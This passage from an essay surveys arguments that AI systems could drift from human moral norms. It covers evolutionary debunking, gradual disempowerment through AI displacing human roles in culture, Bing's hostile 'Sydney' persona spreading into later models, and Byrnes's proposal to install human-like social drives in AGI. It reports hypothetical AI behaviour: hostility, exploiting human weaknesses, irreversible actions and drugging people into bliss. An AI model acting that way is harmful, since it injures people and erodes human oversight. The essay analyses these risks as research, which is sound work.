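An AI might also leave the range because it understood human biases too well. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origin of a value to cast doubt on it. In an example adapted from Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to these arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it favoured values that helped people to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

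Some of these arguments target only certain values. Philosophers have used them against self-interest, retribution and the preference for one's own species, but not against impartial concern for everyone. An AI that accepted several such arguments could end up with a morality that no human population has kept. Dale and Saad point out that this could happen even if the arguments are unsound.

People know these arguments too, and a few have changed their views because of them. Human learning biases, if they exist, would make such views hard to pass on. A philosopher may become convinced that a stranger's child matters as much as her own, but her children will probably still favour their own families. An AI might accept the same conclusion and pass it on intact. Whether that would be bad depends on whether the conclusion is right, and we can't determine that from whether it falls within the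 human moral range.

### Culture that no longer needs human minds

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a similar worry for a different reason. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without AI suddenly seizing power, simply because these systems stop needing people. Its account of culture relies mainly on what happens to the people who carry an idea and says little about innate learning biases.

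Ideas and practices have so far needed human hosts. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they benefit their hosts. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but the harm they can cause has had a limit. A practice that ruins its community tends to disappear when that community loses out to others. A creed that forbids its followers to have children, for instance, has to keep finding converts. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an imperfect guardrail and accept that harmful customs have often lasted.

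In their view, AI could remove the guardrail because it can take over every role that human minds play in culture. *Machine culture*, a paper on how AI affects cultural evolution, divides these roles into producing variants, transmitting them and selecting among them. The printing press changed how Europeans transmitted ideas, but people still had to write the books and decide which to read. If AIs wrote, forwarded and chose most texts, ideas could spread because they were easy for AIs to process and pass on. An ideology could then survive even after destroying its human followers.

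Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern of behaviour passing from one company's model to another's through public text. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, defensive and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would readily act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people were still selecting which behaviour spread. They did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining or alarming, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep the character from appearing. Sydney was also a personality more than a set of norms.

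The researchers also worry that AIs could try out far more versions of an idea than people can, and find ones that exploit human weaknesses before societies learn to resist them. Human biases would not protect anyone in that case, because the successful versions would exploit those biases. This differs from the drift argument, in which norms go astray because the biases are absent.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) defines capture as a process in which AI agents displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture, until the culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise that this has happened. The last condition makes capture hard to test for. If people noticed and protested, the process would not yet count as capture, and if they were content, their culture could be either captured or healthy. Researchers would need another measure, such as how often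 people reject AI proposals and whether those rejections change anything.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A simpler objection is that AIs still depend on people to build chips, run power stations and pay for services, so an AI culture that ruined the people around it would, for now, also ruin itself. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they expect automation to remove this dependence. The strength of their argument therefore depends on how far AI replaces human work in general, which the study of moral learning can't predict.

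Robin Hanson, who worries about drift in human norms, is less worried about AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that digital minds "made in our image" would, like people, take their main norms from their own culture, which might drift as ours does. But he sees no reason for it to drift at a very different rate, relative to the speed of everything else in their world. Selection would probably be stronger, because digital minds could multiply until their wages fell to subsistence, and then groups with harmful norms would fail, as they did among our ancestors.

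The point about drift assumes that digital minds would inherit roughly the human mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for people who campaign for change. This assumption is close to denying the second premise of the drift argument, so the point will not persuade anyone who accepts that premise. The point about selection doesn't depend on this assumption, but selection among digital minds would favour norms that helped them survive. Those norms might include honesty in trade, but needn't include looking after children or the old, since digital minds may have neither.

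### Building in human-like social drives

If the problem is that AIs lack innate biases, developers could try to supply some. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explores this in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: two paths forward*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, and Byrnes considers a kind that would learn and choose much as a human brain does. Language models may be quite different, so his proposal doesn't transfer to them directly.

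Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that make some things rewarding and others unpleasant. He proposes to work out how the drives behind human social and moral feelings work, leave out those that people would rather do without, such as the lust for power, and build the rest into an AGI. The AGI would then develop moral goals from these drives through experience, as people do.

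Byrnes thinks a good upbringing would not be enough without the innate drives humans have. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. He also thinks an AGI that kept learning would outgrow its training, much as adults who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits for ones that suit them better. The same reasoning applies in iterated learning, where the learners' bias outlasts the founders' norm. Byrnes adds that upbringing can still matter, because an AGI might take irreversible actions or alter itself before its early lessons wore off.

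Two of the drives are especially relevant to norms. *Social drives 1* describes "Sympathy Reward", which makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. *Social drives 2* describes "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant when others think well of you, and which Byrnes believes leads people to follow and enforce norms. In cultural evolution terms, sympathy would act as a content bias, because it makes a rule against cruelty easier to accept than one that requires cruelty. Approval is closer to a context bias, because it favours whatever the people around you admire.

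This difference matters if AGIs spend most of their time with one another. An AGI that wanted approval mainly from other AGIs would follow their norms however those norms changed, so the drive for approval could speed up a shared drift. Sympathy would limit some kinds of drift, as long as it stayed directed at people. But Byrnes worries that an AGI with sympathy and little else might decide to drug everyone into permanent bliss, and he hopes that pride in respecting other people's wishes would prevent this.

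Unlike biases that a model picked up from text, installed drives wouldn't wear away along a chain of training, because each new AGI would get them directly from its developers. They might not need to be perfect copies of human drives either. If they raised the machines' prior for returning lost property from 0.2 to 0.5, the chain would settle at 50% even without human lessons.

Byrnes raises several objections himself. Nobody yet understands the human drives well enough to copy them, and a realistic project might capture only the most important ones. Some good drives may be impossible to separate from bad ones. An AGI would also differ from people in its body, its upbringing and perhaps its intelligence, so developers couldn't assume it would behave as people do. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience produce moral views, and no such theory exists. In a comment on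 *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he didn't mean to suggest that Approval Reward would definitely solve the problem.

A perfect copy of human learning biases would keep an AGI within the human moral range, but that range includes slavery and human sacrifice. Developers might not preserve the copy, either. Byrnes expects competition to push them from generous AGIs towards ruthless and selfish ones. If an AGI's sympathy proved inconvenient, a company could weaken it in the next version, which parents can't do with a child.
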